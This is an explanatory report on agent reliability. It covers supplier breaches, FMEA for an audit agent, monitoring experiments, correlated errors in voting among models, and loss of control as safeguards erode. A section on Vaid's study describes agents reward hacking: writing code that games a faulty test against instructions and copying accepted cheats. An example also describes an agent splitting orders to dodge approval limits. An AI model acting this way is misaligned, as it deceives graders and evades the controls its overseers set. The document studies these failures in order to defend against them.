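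Published research gives less guidance on protecting tools than on attacks on what the model reads. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt mainly with threats such as prompt injection, and 4.7% with weaknesses in the agent's actions, such as tool misuse. Papers on attacks outnumbered those on defences by 3.9 to 1.

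### Connected tools as suppliers

A supplier's update can give an agent more power even if the company changes none of its own settings. GitHub's August 2025 release, which introduced the secret scan, also added reviewer requests to the tool that updates pull requests, so agents already allowed to use that tool became slightly more powerful. GitHub later let customers enable individual tools. This keeps out new tools, but updates can still change the ones already in use, so the company still has to read the release notes.

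Suppliers also hold tokens for their customers' systems. Airbyte, whose software copies data between business applications and databases, stores the credentials for both ends. Tricot (2026), in *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident*, traces a break-in at Airbyte to one of its MCP servers, which had insufficient security controls, and to a tool for building connectors that could reach the internal network.

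The intruder first read customers' credentials at 6:20 p.m. on 16 November 2026. Airbyte declared a security incident at 10:36 p.m. and had shut down the whole cloud service by 4:45 the next morning. Airbyte confirmed, or could not rule out, that the intruder had read the credentials of about 20% of its cloud customers. Tricot, Airbyte's chief executive, believes the attack was part of a wave that autonomous AI agents made possible.

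Customers who changed their passwords after the first warning could still have exposed the new ones. On 25 November, the intruder published tampered versions of Airbyte's software, including nine connectors, which could send credentials to an outside server. Some cloud customers' jobs ran these versions before Airbyte replaced them that day. Companies that install such software themselves can reduce this risk by specifying the exact build they have tested, so that a replacement under the same name does not run.

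Tricot reports that neither Airbyte nor the forensic firm it hired found evidence that the intruder took the data customers were copying. But Airbyte could not see everything that someone might have done in a customer's database with a stolen password. It told affected customers to search their access logs from 16 November until the day they replaced each credential. A customer without those logs may never know whether its data leaked.

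Some of the evidence of a leak may be in logs that only a supplier holds. After a June 2026 breach at Klue, a market intelligence supplier, the security firm Huntress advised companies to request missing logs from their suppliers (Millward, 2026, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*). A company can get these logs more easily if its contract already specifies which ones the supplier must keep and how quickly it must hand them over.

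Contracts should also require prompt and specific warnings. In August 2025, thieves used tokens from Drift, an AI chatbot service owned by Salesloft, to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the theft began as early as 8 August. On 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce in a notice that did not mention stolen tokens. On 28 August, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A customer can follow such advice quickly only if it has a list of those tokens.

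The list of connected tools should include tools that employees connect themselves and integrations that nobody uses any more. Vercel (2026) traced a break-in to Context.ai, an outside AI tool that a Vercel employee used. At Klue, according to Huntress, the intruder apparently used a still-valid credential from an abandoned prototype.

Airbyte has since replaced long-lived credentials with short-lived ones that have narrower permissions. This limits how long a thief can use a credential and what they can access with it. Customers of Airbyte Flex were unaffected because they run the part of the service that handles their data on their own infrastructure, isolated from Airbyte's cloud. This setup requires them to maintain more infrastructure.

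## An audit agent's failures ranked with FMEA

A company's year-end accounts should include everything it owes for goods it has received. Suppose a supplier delivers steel on 28 December and sends the invoice on 9 January. The company owed the money in December, and leaving it out of the accounts makes the company look healthier than it is. Auditors call an omitted debt like this an unrecorded liability. To find these, they read invoices and payments from the weeks after year-end and check when the goods arrived.

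An agent can do much of this reading and comparing. It can also cause a loss by missing a bill, without any attacker or destructive command. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) suits this work because the job consists of separate steps, and an analyst can ask how each one might fail.

### The failure table

*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out the usual procedure. The team starts from what each part of the system should do, then records each failure's causes and its effects on the next step and on the whole system. Five rows of the audit agent's table might look like this.

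| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Detection | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a December delivery billed in January | The agent goes by the invoice date | The accounts understate what the company owes | An auditor rechecks a sample of cleared invoices | Ordinary code compares the delivery date with the year-end |
| Reads the wrong amount | The scan is poor | The liability is too high or too low | Code adds up the invoice lines | A person reads unclear scans |
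| Reads a delivery note as an invoice | An earlier step drops the document type | The delivery date is missing | Code counts empty fields | The software chooses the fields by document type |
| Passes an invoice without comparing it with anything | The related documents never reach the comparing step | Reviewers trust a check that never happened | A log lists the documents used in each check | The software refuses a "pass" if a document is missing |
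| Flags a bill that is already in the books | The ledger spells the supplier's name differently | Staff waste time on a false alarm | An auditor looks up the bill | Code matches invoice numbers first |

Barsalou (2022) points out in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* that the same event can be a cause, a failure mode or an effect. Which column it belongs in depends on the step being analyzed. A misread delivery date is a failure mode of the reading step but a cause of failure in the comparing step. A team that doesn't agree at the start on how to classify such events will list the same problem twice.

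### Risk priority numbers

The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 on severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). A high detection score means the failure is hard to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number (RPN), which ranges from 1 to 1,000.

The training company Omnex (2019) reproduces the scales that carmakers use. A severity of 9 means breaking regulations, which fits a missed liability in audited accounts, while a 4 covers work that somebody has to redo, which fits a false alarm. The scores below are invented. The last column gives the rating from Action Priority, a newer method.

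| Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes an invoice without comparing it | 9 | 2 | 9 | 162 | High |
| Flags a bill already in the books | 4 | 6 | 4 | 96 | Medium |
| Misses a December delivery | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 | Medium |
| Reads the wrong amount | 7 | 4 | 3 | 84 | Medium |
| Reads a delivery note as an invoice | 7 | 3 | 2 | 42 | Low |

The false alarm scores 4 × 6 × 4 = 96, and the missed liability scores 9 × 2 × 5 = 90. A team working down the list would therefore deal with wasted staff time before false accounts.

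This happens because the formula weights the three scores equally, so frequent, mildly annoying failures can outrank rare, grave ones. Multiplying the scores is also doubtful because, as Quality Digest explains, they only put failures in order. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no fixed meaning. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) called the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

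### What replaced the number

The car industry's manual, from AIAG (2008), suggested that teams not use the RPN as their main measure of risk. In 2019, AIAG and its German counterpart VDA replaced the RPN with Action Priority, a table that rates each of the 1,000 combinations of scores high, medium or low. Severity counts most and detection least. For a high rating, the team must act or write down why the existing controls are enough. SAE International's *J1739* (2021) also introduced Action Priority, although Barsalou notes that the standard still allows the RPN.

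Action Priority only partly fixes the problem in this example, because it rates both failures medium. The 2019 handbook also recommends that managers review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, which separates the two. A more realistic detection score would separate them too. The handbook reserves a 5 or 6 for detection methods with a proven record and gives unproven methods a 7 or 8. Few companies have a proven record of catching an agent's mistakes. If the team scores detection at 7, the missed liability moves to high priority.

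The new method can also reduce the workload. Barsalou generated 10,000 random combinations of scores. Of these, 5,141 had an RPN of 100 or more, the older rule's threshold for action, while 3,199 had a high Action Priority. The older rule would have missed 249 of the high-priority combinations because their RPNs were below 100. But a company that also acted on medium ratings would not reduce its workload. Real tables may give different proportions because their scores are not spread evenly.

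The occurrence score of 2 for missed deliveries looks too low, and no ranking method can correct a bad score. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, tested agents on the tax filings of imaginary Brazilian companies. On poor scans, one of the better agents found only 8 of 18 cut-off violations, which are items booked in the wrong period. If the team raised the score to 7, the RPN would rise from 90 to 315.

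The same tests support the safeguard in the first row, but they also show how it can fail. Simple fixed rules, written after the kinds of defect were known, found every cut-off violation in the books. But when the researchers changed the delivery stamps to show the month as a word, the rules missed all 15 stamps that contradicted the books, and an agent found all 15. A safeguard can have its own failure modes, and the important ones should be included as rows in the table.

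Theodoro and Theodoro, who work for the software company Avenza Cloud, also avoid the scoring problem by estimating the cost of each error in money. They assume a 15% chance that the tax authority investigates and a fine of 75% on top of the amount at stake. Missing a R$40,000 item then costs 0.15 × 1.75 × 40,000 = R$10,500 on average. They assume a false alarm takes R$250 of staff time, so one miss costs as much as 42 false alarms. This multiplication is sound because the quantities have real units, but the ranking depends on the assumed 15% and R$250.

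An agent can still raise many false alarms. In a later, exploratory test, adding an agent to the fixed rules produced 9 more correct findings and 123 false ones.

### Sorting alerts from a running agent

Engineers usually carry out FMEA before a product goes into use. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) use FMEA's severity classes to decide which alerts from a running agent a person should look at.

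The audit agent tests for unrecorded liabilities. It processed 120 bundles of documents from fictional manufacturing companies, each with ten files such as invoices, purchase orders, shipping documents and bank statements. Twenty bundles were clean. Each of the other 100 contained one planted error: a wrong total, unit price, quantity, supplier detail or date. The errors ranged from large discrepancies to barely noticeable ones. The agent also processed a clean version of each of these 100 bundles, for a total of 220 runs.

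The agent had two known defects, listed in the third and fourth rows of the failure table. One step identified each document's type but did not pass it on, so the next step read every document as an invoice. The step that should have compared documents received none and reported "pass" every time.

Boston and colleagues monitored the agent's records with simple rules and statistics at three scopes. Within-run monitors mostly compared the documents of a single run with one another. Cross-run monitors compared one run with all the others. A structural monitor checked whether the agent had processed every document on the list it received.

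Each alert then got one of four severity classes adapted from the US military standard MIL-STD-882E. People investigate alerts in the top two classes. "Marginal" alerts, where results are degraded but usable, go to automated tracking.

| Scope | Alerts | To automated tracking | To people | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-run | 10,136 | 10,136 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Cross-run | 97 | 74 | 23 | 1.25 |
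| Structural | 220 | 0 | 220 | 0.00 |
| Total | 10,453 | 10,210 | 243 | |

The last column is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The main within-run monitor raised about 46 alerts in every run, so its variation was close to zero. The cross-run monitors raised one or two alerts in 41% of runs and none in the rest.

Boston and colleagues treat this variation as a clue to the kind of fault. They take a steady stream of identical alerts as a sign of a defect built into the system, and irregular alerts as a sign of behaviour that changes from run to run. The first inference is sensible, but the second is weaker because any rare alert produces a high figure. A monitor that fired exactly once in a random 41% of runs would score about 1.20, whatever the cause.

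### What the sorting achieved

People had to look at 243 alerts instead of 10,453, a 43-fold reduction. Most of that effort would still have been wasted, because 220 of the alerts came from one error in the test software. It had counted hidden files created by macOS, so it listed 20 documents where only 10 existed, and the structural monitor reported this mismatch in all 220 runs. The other 23 alerts were about the agent itself.

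A more important defect was ranked too low. The agent read every document as an invoice, which caused nearly all of the 10,057 alerts from the main within-run monitor. These alerts were rated "marginal", so the software sent them to automated tracking. But an audit agent that cannot read a delivery note fits the critical class, which covers failures that produce materially incorrect results or miss significant findings.

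The sorting went wrong because the researchers fixed a severity for each monitor in advance, so an alert's class depended on which monitor raised it and not on what happened in that run. The full method also considers probability and exposure (how much of the system a failure affects), but the experiment used severity alone. Including probability would have helped, because under Action Priority a failure with a severity of 5 and an occurrence of 10 rates at least medium, however easy it is to detect. A company could get the same benefit by adding a rule to group the copies of any alert that appears in every run and send one to an engineer.

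The monitors also need checking. One timing monitor was set to alert only when a value was more than three standard deviations from its group's average. In a group of ten, the typical number of documents in a run, no value can be that far out, and the monitor raised no alerts.

### Why the planted errors stayed hidden

Boston and colleagues' central hypothesis was that the variation in alerts would distinguish runs with planted errors from clean ones. It failed, because the variation looked the same in both across the 100 pairs, even though a quarter of the errors were large discrepancies that the designers had rated easy.

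The agent's own output was no better, because it reported "no findings generated" for every document, with or without an error. A manager would have seen a clean audit result and the monitors' usual alerts, while every planted error went undetected.

Boston and colleagues explain that the integration defects masked the errors. The agent misread the documents in the same way whatever they contained, so a wrong total changed nothing that the monitors could measure. This certainly explains why the agent flagged no mismatches, since a step that receives no documents cannot compare them.

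It may also explain why the monitors raised no alerts, but that is less certain. The monitors measured things like how completely the agent filled in fields and how long each step took, and even a properly working agent might miss a wrong total without changing those measurements. The researchers did not repair the two defects and repeat the runs, which would have settled the question. They only predict what would happen after such repairs.

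### Relying on monitoring early in a deployment

Four of the five authors work at Reins AI, an agent reliability company, and they advise deploying monitoring early. The experiment partly supports this, since about 46 identical alerts in every run would lead an attentive engineer to the invoice defect. But the researchers knew about both defects beforehand, so the experiment does not show that a team without that knowledge would find them.

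It much more strongly supports the warning that steady alerts early in a deployment are no evidence that an agent's conclusions are correct. A company that replaced its auditors with the agent because the alerts had stayed the same for three months would be relying on a measurement that could not detect the errors the company cared about.

The remedy is to plant errors, as Boston and colleagues did. An audit firm could change some totals and dates in old files, then count how many changes the agent reports and how many alter the alerts. If both counts are near zero, the firm should repair the connections between the steps before it tunes any monitor. Auditors need to keep doing the test themselves until the agent finds most of the planted errors.

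The planted errors should cover different kinds of documents. Both defects in the experiment affected every run in the same way, so they hid every error. But a defect that cuts off long documents would hide only the errors on their last pages, and a test that used only short invoices would miss it.

The numbers come from synthetic documents, one audit procedure and one unfinished agent, so they will not apply to other companies. The masking is easier to generalise, because it follows from how the steps were connected.

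### The AI-FMEA table

Pan and colleagues propose an extended table, called AI-FMEA, for an earlier stage of the work. It lists 12 failure modes with their typical causes, signals and controls. For example, the signals of unsupported statements include missing citations, and the controls include checks on sources. The table also assigns each failure mode to a level: a technical component, the agent's working loop, its conduct, or a network of agents and its governance.

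The table has no scores for severity, occurrence or detection, so a company can use it to find failures but not to rank them. This is reasonable for a general list, because a wrong amount that is a nuisance in an expenses report may be serious in an audit, and each company has to set its own severity scores. Pan and colleagues also point out that a company can't calculate a failure rate from incident reports unless somebody records how much the system was used, so most occurrence scores are guesses.

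The list works fairly well for the audit agent. The lost document type resembles "multi-agent information loss", in which facts disappear when one agent hands work to another. The suggested control, a structured handoff, would have prevented the loss. Pan and colleagues list this failure under networks of agents, but the audit system lost the information between steps of a single process. An analyst who skipped the multi-agent entries would have missed the most useful one.

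The two approaches can inform each other. Pan and colleagues recommend a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). A team using one records each failure and its repair, then compares the failure rate before and after. Boston and colleagues predict that alerts from the main within-run monitor will fall from about 46 per run to nearly zero once someone repairs the invoice defect. A team that recorded the actual change could replace a guessed occurrence score with a measured one.

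### When every component works as designed

FMEA assumes that a single cause is enough to produce a failure. Omnex teaches its trainees this and refers them to fault trees for failures that need several causes at once. Failures in which nothing breaks are even harder to fit into an FMEA table.

Suppose the audit agent examines all payments made up to the end of January, because the client normally pays within 30 days. In November, the client starts paying after 60 days to save cash, so its payment software pays for December's deliveries in February. The agent reads every January payment correctly, compares it with the right documents and finds nothing wrong, even though the accounts omit a month of bills. An analyst who asks how each step could fail has no reason to add a row for this failure to the FMEA table, because every step worked correctly.

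*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. A system retrieved documents and passed them to a language model, which used them to answer questions. Rebuilding the search index changed how the system calculated similarity between texts, so the model received irrelevant documents and wrote confident wrong answers. Every component kept passing its health checks, and nobody noticed for 11 days that the system's accuracy score had fallen from 0.82 to 0.59.

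A team can extend FMEA by adding a row for each handoff and asking what must be true of the input for the receiving step to work. That might have caught the rebuilt index. It would probably not have led anyone to the payment terms, because the client's payment software is not part of the agent. STPA gives the analyst a better chance of finding them because it starts from the loss. *A system safety approach* (2019) compared the two methods on a radiotherapy machine, and STPA yielded more causal scenarios, although one device is a narrow basis for a general claim.

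The audit firm can also have an auditor take a sample of December's delivery notes and look for each one in the ledger. This check would reveal the missing bills regardless of when the client paid them.

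## Failures that spread or share a cause among several agents

A company with several agents often has them pass work to one another, so one agent's mistake becomes another's input. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warn that agents which are safe individually may not be safe together. Their guidance covers agents that a single company controls. One of their examples is employee onboarding, in which an HR agent processes the hire, an IT agent grants access and a finance agent sets up payroll. They mention this workflow only in passing, so the details below are invented.

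### One wrong job grade

The company hires an analyst at grade 4, but the HR agent misreads the scanned contract and records grade 7. The IT and finance agents then correctly apply the company's rules for grade 7. The IT agent gives the analyst grade 7 access, including salary files and the right to approve purchases, and the finance agent sets the salary at $9,000 a month instead of $5,000.

The error also gets harder to notice as it spreads. A manager who compares payroll with the HR record will find that they match, because the finance agent took the grade from that record. To catch the mistake, the manager needs a source that does not depend on the HR agent, such as the signed contract or the budget for the post. Besides correcting the HR record, somebody has to withdraw the access, recover the overpaid salary and review any purchases the analyst approved.

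Reid and colleagues describe a larger failure of this kind in a manufacturer's supply chain. A forecasting agent that handles complex market data well misreads a bar chart and reports 105,000 units instead of 10,500. Other agents then order materials, book overtime and reserve trucks. A person would probably question a tenfold jump, but agents typically accept one another's figures. Ordinary code can check for such discrepancies. In onboarding, it could hold any hire whose grade differs from the advertised one.

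### Six ways a group of agents can fail

The table applies Reid and colleagues' six failure modes to onboarding, with a test for each based on their suggestions.

| Failure mode | What happens | Onboarding example | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | Other agents build on one agent's error | Access and pay follow the misread grade | Insert a wrong grade and trace how far it gets |
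| Communication failure | Agents understand a message differently or lose part of it | HR calls the analyst "active" once the contract is signed, so IT opens the accounts three weeks early | Search the agents' messages for ambiguous terms |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models make the same mistake | The HR agent and a checking agent both misread an unusual contract layout | Give every agent the same difficult contracts and compare the errors |
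| Conformity bias | Agents adopt an answer because others gave it | The checking agent reads grade 4, sees HR's 7 and changes its answer | Compare answers before and after the agents see one another's |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent has a wrong picture of what others know or will do | HR corrects the grade but does not tell IT, which has already granted access | Have each agent predict what the others will do next |
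| Mixed motives | Agents pursue targets that conflict | IT grants broad access to avoid later requests, while finance cancels software licences to cut costs | Simulate several months and compare each agent's target with the overall result |

Monoculture collapse and conformity bias can look the same in a log because both lead agents to agree on a wrong answer. A company can tell them apart by asking each agent separately. If the agents still give the same wrong answer, the company needs a different model or a different kind of check. If they now disagree, it should stop showing them one another's answers.

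Mixed motives can also defeat controls designed for people. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a purchasing agent splits large orders into amounts of $9,999 because anything over $10,000 needs approval.

These examples are hypothetical, and Reid and colleagues acknowledged in July 2025 that there was little data on real failures. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, have since classified 1,196 failures of agent software that developers reported on GitHub. Research papers emphasised planning and reasoning, but the GitHub failures were concentrated in carrying out actions, including problems with tools, APIs and infrastructure. This difference may arise because developers notice a broken tool more easily than a bad plan. Even so, a team that looks only for the six failure modes could overlook a payroll service that stops responding.

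### How errors add up along a chain

Onboarding might take 20 steps, from reading the contract to sending the first payslip. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all 20 succeed is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

A company that hires 500 people a year would make at least one error in about 91 cases. To get 99% of cases entirely right, it would need each step to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

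This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. If a check after each step repairs half of the errors, each step succeeds 99.5% of the time and the whole chain about 90%. Shared causes also raise the chain's success rate, because they concentrate errors in fewer cases. Suppose an unreadable contract makes all 20 steps fail in 1% of cases and nothing else goes wrong. Each step still succeeds 99% of the time, and so does the whole chain. The company will therefore learn more from counting correct complete cases than from multiplying the success rates of the steps.

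### Voting and the beta factor

Shared causes do the opposite when agents check one another. Suppose five agents each read the contract, and the company uses the grade that most of them report. Each agent errs 5% of the time. If they err independently and always report the same wrong grade, the chance of a wrong majority is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

The three terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five agents are wrong. The 10 and the 5 are the number of ways to choose three and four agents out of five. The terms add up to 0.12%, about one-fortieth of a single agent's error rate. If the agents report different wrong grades, a wrong majority is even less likely.

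Independence is as doubtful here as it was for the two filters against data leaks. Nuclear engineers developed the beta-factor model in the 1970s for backup equipment that can fail together. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that affects every component at once, and that the rest are independent. For agents with error rate p:

P(wrong majority) ≈ βp + M((1 − β)p)

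Here M(x) is the chance of a wrong majority among independent agents that each err at rate x. If a tenth of errors are shared, the first term is 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%. The remaining 4.5% error rate adds about 0.09%, for a total of about 0.6%, five times the figure for independent errors. Adding agents reduces only the second term, so the error rate would still be 0.5% with a hundred agents.

Agents can also make the same errors just because some cases are harder than others. Suppose nine contracts in ten are clear and no agent misreads them, but on the tenth each agent has a 50% chance of reporting the same wrong grade. Each agent then errs on 5% of all contracts. A majority of the five agents is wrong on half of the hard contracts, so the vote has the same 5% error rate as a single agent.

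### How often models make the same mistakes

Long before language models, software engineers doubted that separately written programs would fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson (who later developed STPA) had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-launch program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

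*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Out of a million test inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. With independent failures, the average would have fallen below one, so in the beta-factor model about a third of the failures were shared. Voting was still worthwhile, and 68% of the three-program groups had no failures. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and rewriting those parts would cost a company less than adding programs.

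Using different models reduces shared failures somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) that voting among five programs written by different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure fell below 30%.

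Better models may not prevent agents from making the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choices. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

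Two studies measured the effect on panels of models that judge other work, much as a checking agent does. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models approve or reject claims, mathematical solutions and programs. Asking the same model again produced nearly the same errors. Between model families, underlying tendencies to err had a correlation of about 0.6. According to Li and Hai's formula for a simple committee, members with that correlation and a 5% error rate would still reach a wrong majority 1.7% of the time, however many voted.

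Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The panel was about as accurate as its best member on this dataset and clearly less accurate on two others. Even when all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. Human readers also disagreed on many of Kohli's questions, so models may share fewer errors on clear-cut tasks such as reading a job grade. However, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of answers correct, while the best single model got 90.5%.

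### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) proposes voting to make agents reliable enough for business use. The name comes from a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities. The software divides a task into small actions and attempts each one five times, using different inexpensive models or repeated runs of the same one. It groups answers with similar meanings and chooses one from the largest group. If the vote is too divided, it adds attempts, up to 13.

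Patel and colleagues at Lyzr report on processing financial documents, routing customer support requests and analysing contracts. They say voting cut the error rate from 5% to 0.11% with five attempts and to 3.4 per million with up to 13, at 80% lower cost.

The reliability figures appear to be calculated rather than measured. According to the appendix, they follow from the formula for independent errors, and the paper does not report how many actions the software performed. Observing a rate of 3.4 per million would require checking around a million actions. The formula also gives about 1 error per million for 13 attempts, while 3.4 is the manufacturing standard's limit.

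The share of votes that needed extra attempts, 11%, looks more like an observation, and it fits the assumptions poorly. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 5%, at least two of five attempts would be wrong only about 2% of the time. If a contested vote means a split of that kind, the models probably disagreed more often on hard actions, with the same clustering of errors that made voting useless for the hard contracts above. The written procedure also accepts any answer with 60% of the vote, so a wrong 3–2 majority would pass without extra attempts, although in the case studies such splits trigger them.

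Patel and colleagues do consider shared errors. They report a correlation of about 0.08 between different model families, and their formula for correlated errors works much like the beta-factor model. With 13 attempts, it gives:

0.08 × 5% + 0.92 × 0.0001% ≈ 0.4%

That is 4,000 errors per million, more than 1,000 times the standard. They nevertheless conclude that the design could tolerate a correlation of 0.99, but the expression they use gives the share of errors that must be independent. With 13 attempts, the design would meet the standard only if no more than about one error in 20,000 were shared. If the correlation were 0.39, as in Kohli's panel, the error rate would be about 2%.

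Reducing errors from 5% to 0.4% would still be a large improvement. Divided votes also help show when a person should review a decision. In one of the case studies, a 3–2 split over the severity of a security problem prompted a human review. But when the agents all make the same error, they vote the same way, so the error would not trigger a review. For job grades, one check against the job advertisement would protect the company more than eight more readings of the same contract.

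### How cheating spread between agents

Agents that see one another's work can also pick up errors they would seldom make alone. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. In reward hacking, an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents by Vaid's count, most running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

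Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. Each agent was instructed not to write code specially to pass a test, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

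Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their code. The software labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the record was still empty. A follow-up experiment traced this to one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

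Rejecting the cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because an "accepted" label works as permission and because the code gives them a method that passes the test. Agents can still see that method in the code when the cheat has been rejected.

To study larger groups, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid instructed one agent to cheat in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

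Warnings worked best before the software had accepted a cheat. In a team experiment, 82% of warned agents cheated when the copied code was marked as accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label.

The evidence that exposure causes cheating is strong, because Vaid often changed only one feature of the record and compared the results. The rates are less likely to apply elsewhere, because they varied by model, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Cheating by GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 17% to 58% after one accepted cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials with an accepted cheat in view.

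A similar failure could occur in onboarding. Suppose a faulty form rejects grade 4 for analysts, so one agent enters grade 7 to get the application through. The shared log marks the entry as accepted, and other agents copy it. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. In this case, the test could compare the grade with the signed contract, which the agents entering grades cannot influence.

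The company could also start a fresh agent for each employee. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. If agents vote on a grade, the software should hide their answers until all of them have voted.

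### Testing in stages

Because groups of agents can behave differently from their individual members, Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system in four stages: simulation, sandboxed testing, a limited pilot, and full deployment with monitoring. Each stage exposes the company to more potential harm, so the company should investigate unexpected behavior before moving on.

In a simulation, the real agents process records of invented employees in a simplified environment. The company can insert a wrong grade, repeat the run many times and count how often the error reaches payroll. This shows how errors spread, but not how often the HR agent will misread real contracts.

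Sandboxed testing uses realistic but isolated copies of the HR, IT and payroll systems. It can reveal problems that a simplified environment leaves out, such as two systems that use different codes for the same grade. A sandbox is also a good place for red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail, for example by supplying contradictory contracts, blocking messages between agents or replacing one agent with a faulty one. Like fault injection, red teaming reveals rare failures quickly but gives little idea of how often they will happen.

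Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor to allow for the differences between simulation and real use. If 0.2% of simulated cases fail and the factor is 5, the company plans for a 1% failure rate. They advise a larger factor for more complex settings but give no method for calculating it. The approach also doesn't help when a test finds no failures, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

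A pilot uses real contracts, perhaps from one department, and staff check the agents' work. Reid and colleagues warn that this extra oversight can hide coordination problems. If a clerk corrects the grade before the IT agent sees it, the company won't see the wrong access rights that would have followed. The company should therefore record every correction, since each one marks an error that the agents would otherwise have passed on.

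After full deployment, the company can compare a sample of payroll records with the signed contracts and give employees a way to report mistakes. Monitoring can reveal failures nobody thought to simulate, but only after they have affected somebody. After updating any agent, the company should rerun the whole workflow, because a new version of the HR agent may write messages that the unchanged IT agent misinterprets.

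## How safeguards on a coding agent weaken in daily use

Agents that pass every test before deployment can still become less safe afterwards, because the people around them gradually relax the safeguards. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues examine how this could happen at a company that develops advanced AI and uses a coding agent on its own software. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

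*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising oversight. The gradual weakening of safeguards is passive, so it can happen without the agent resisting anyone.

The researchers analyzed a generic company and reconstructed its safeguards from laws and from documents that AI developers have published. They assumed that the company monitors the agent, restricts what it can reach, and has people review the agent's code before adding it to the product.

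### The same structure in an ordinary company

An ordinary company with a coding agent has much the same structure. A developer gives the agent tasks, the agent writes code, a reviewer decides whether to accept it, and somebody sets the rules. Carlucci and colleagues expect their procedures to work unchanged for a specific deployment once the analyst puts in that company's controls and data. Many organisations could now try this. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects coding agents work on has more than doubled since late 2025.

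An AI developer's agent may influence how the company trains and tests its models, which a retailer's agent cannot do. The AI developer also chooses when to introduce a new model, while a retailer may learn of a switch only after its supplier has made it. A small company may have no monitoring team, so one person may set the rules, review the code and read the alerts. But any company can watch its own staff at work, which outside researchers cannot do.

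### How FRAM works

The main method in the analysis is FRAM. *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hollnagel, 2018) starts from the idea that work goes well and goes badly for much the same reasons. Instructions never cover every situation, and people are usually short of time or information, so they adjust what they do. These adjustments are approximate and nearly always good enough. Occasionally several of them coincide and produce a bad outcome, although none was large enough to count as a failure. Hollnagel calls this functional resonance, by analogy with the small, repeated forces that can shake a structure apart.

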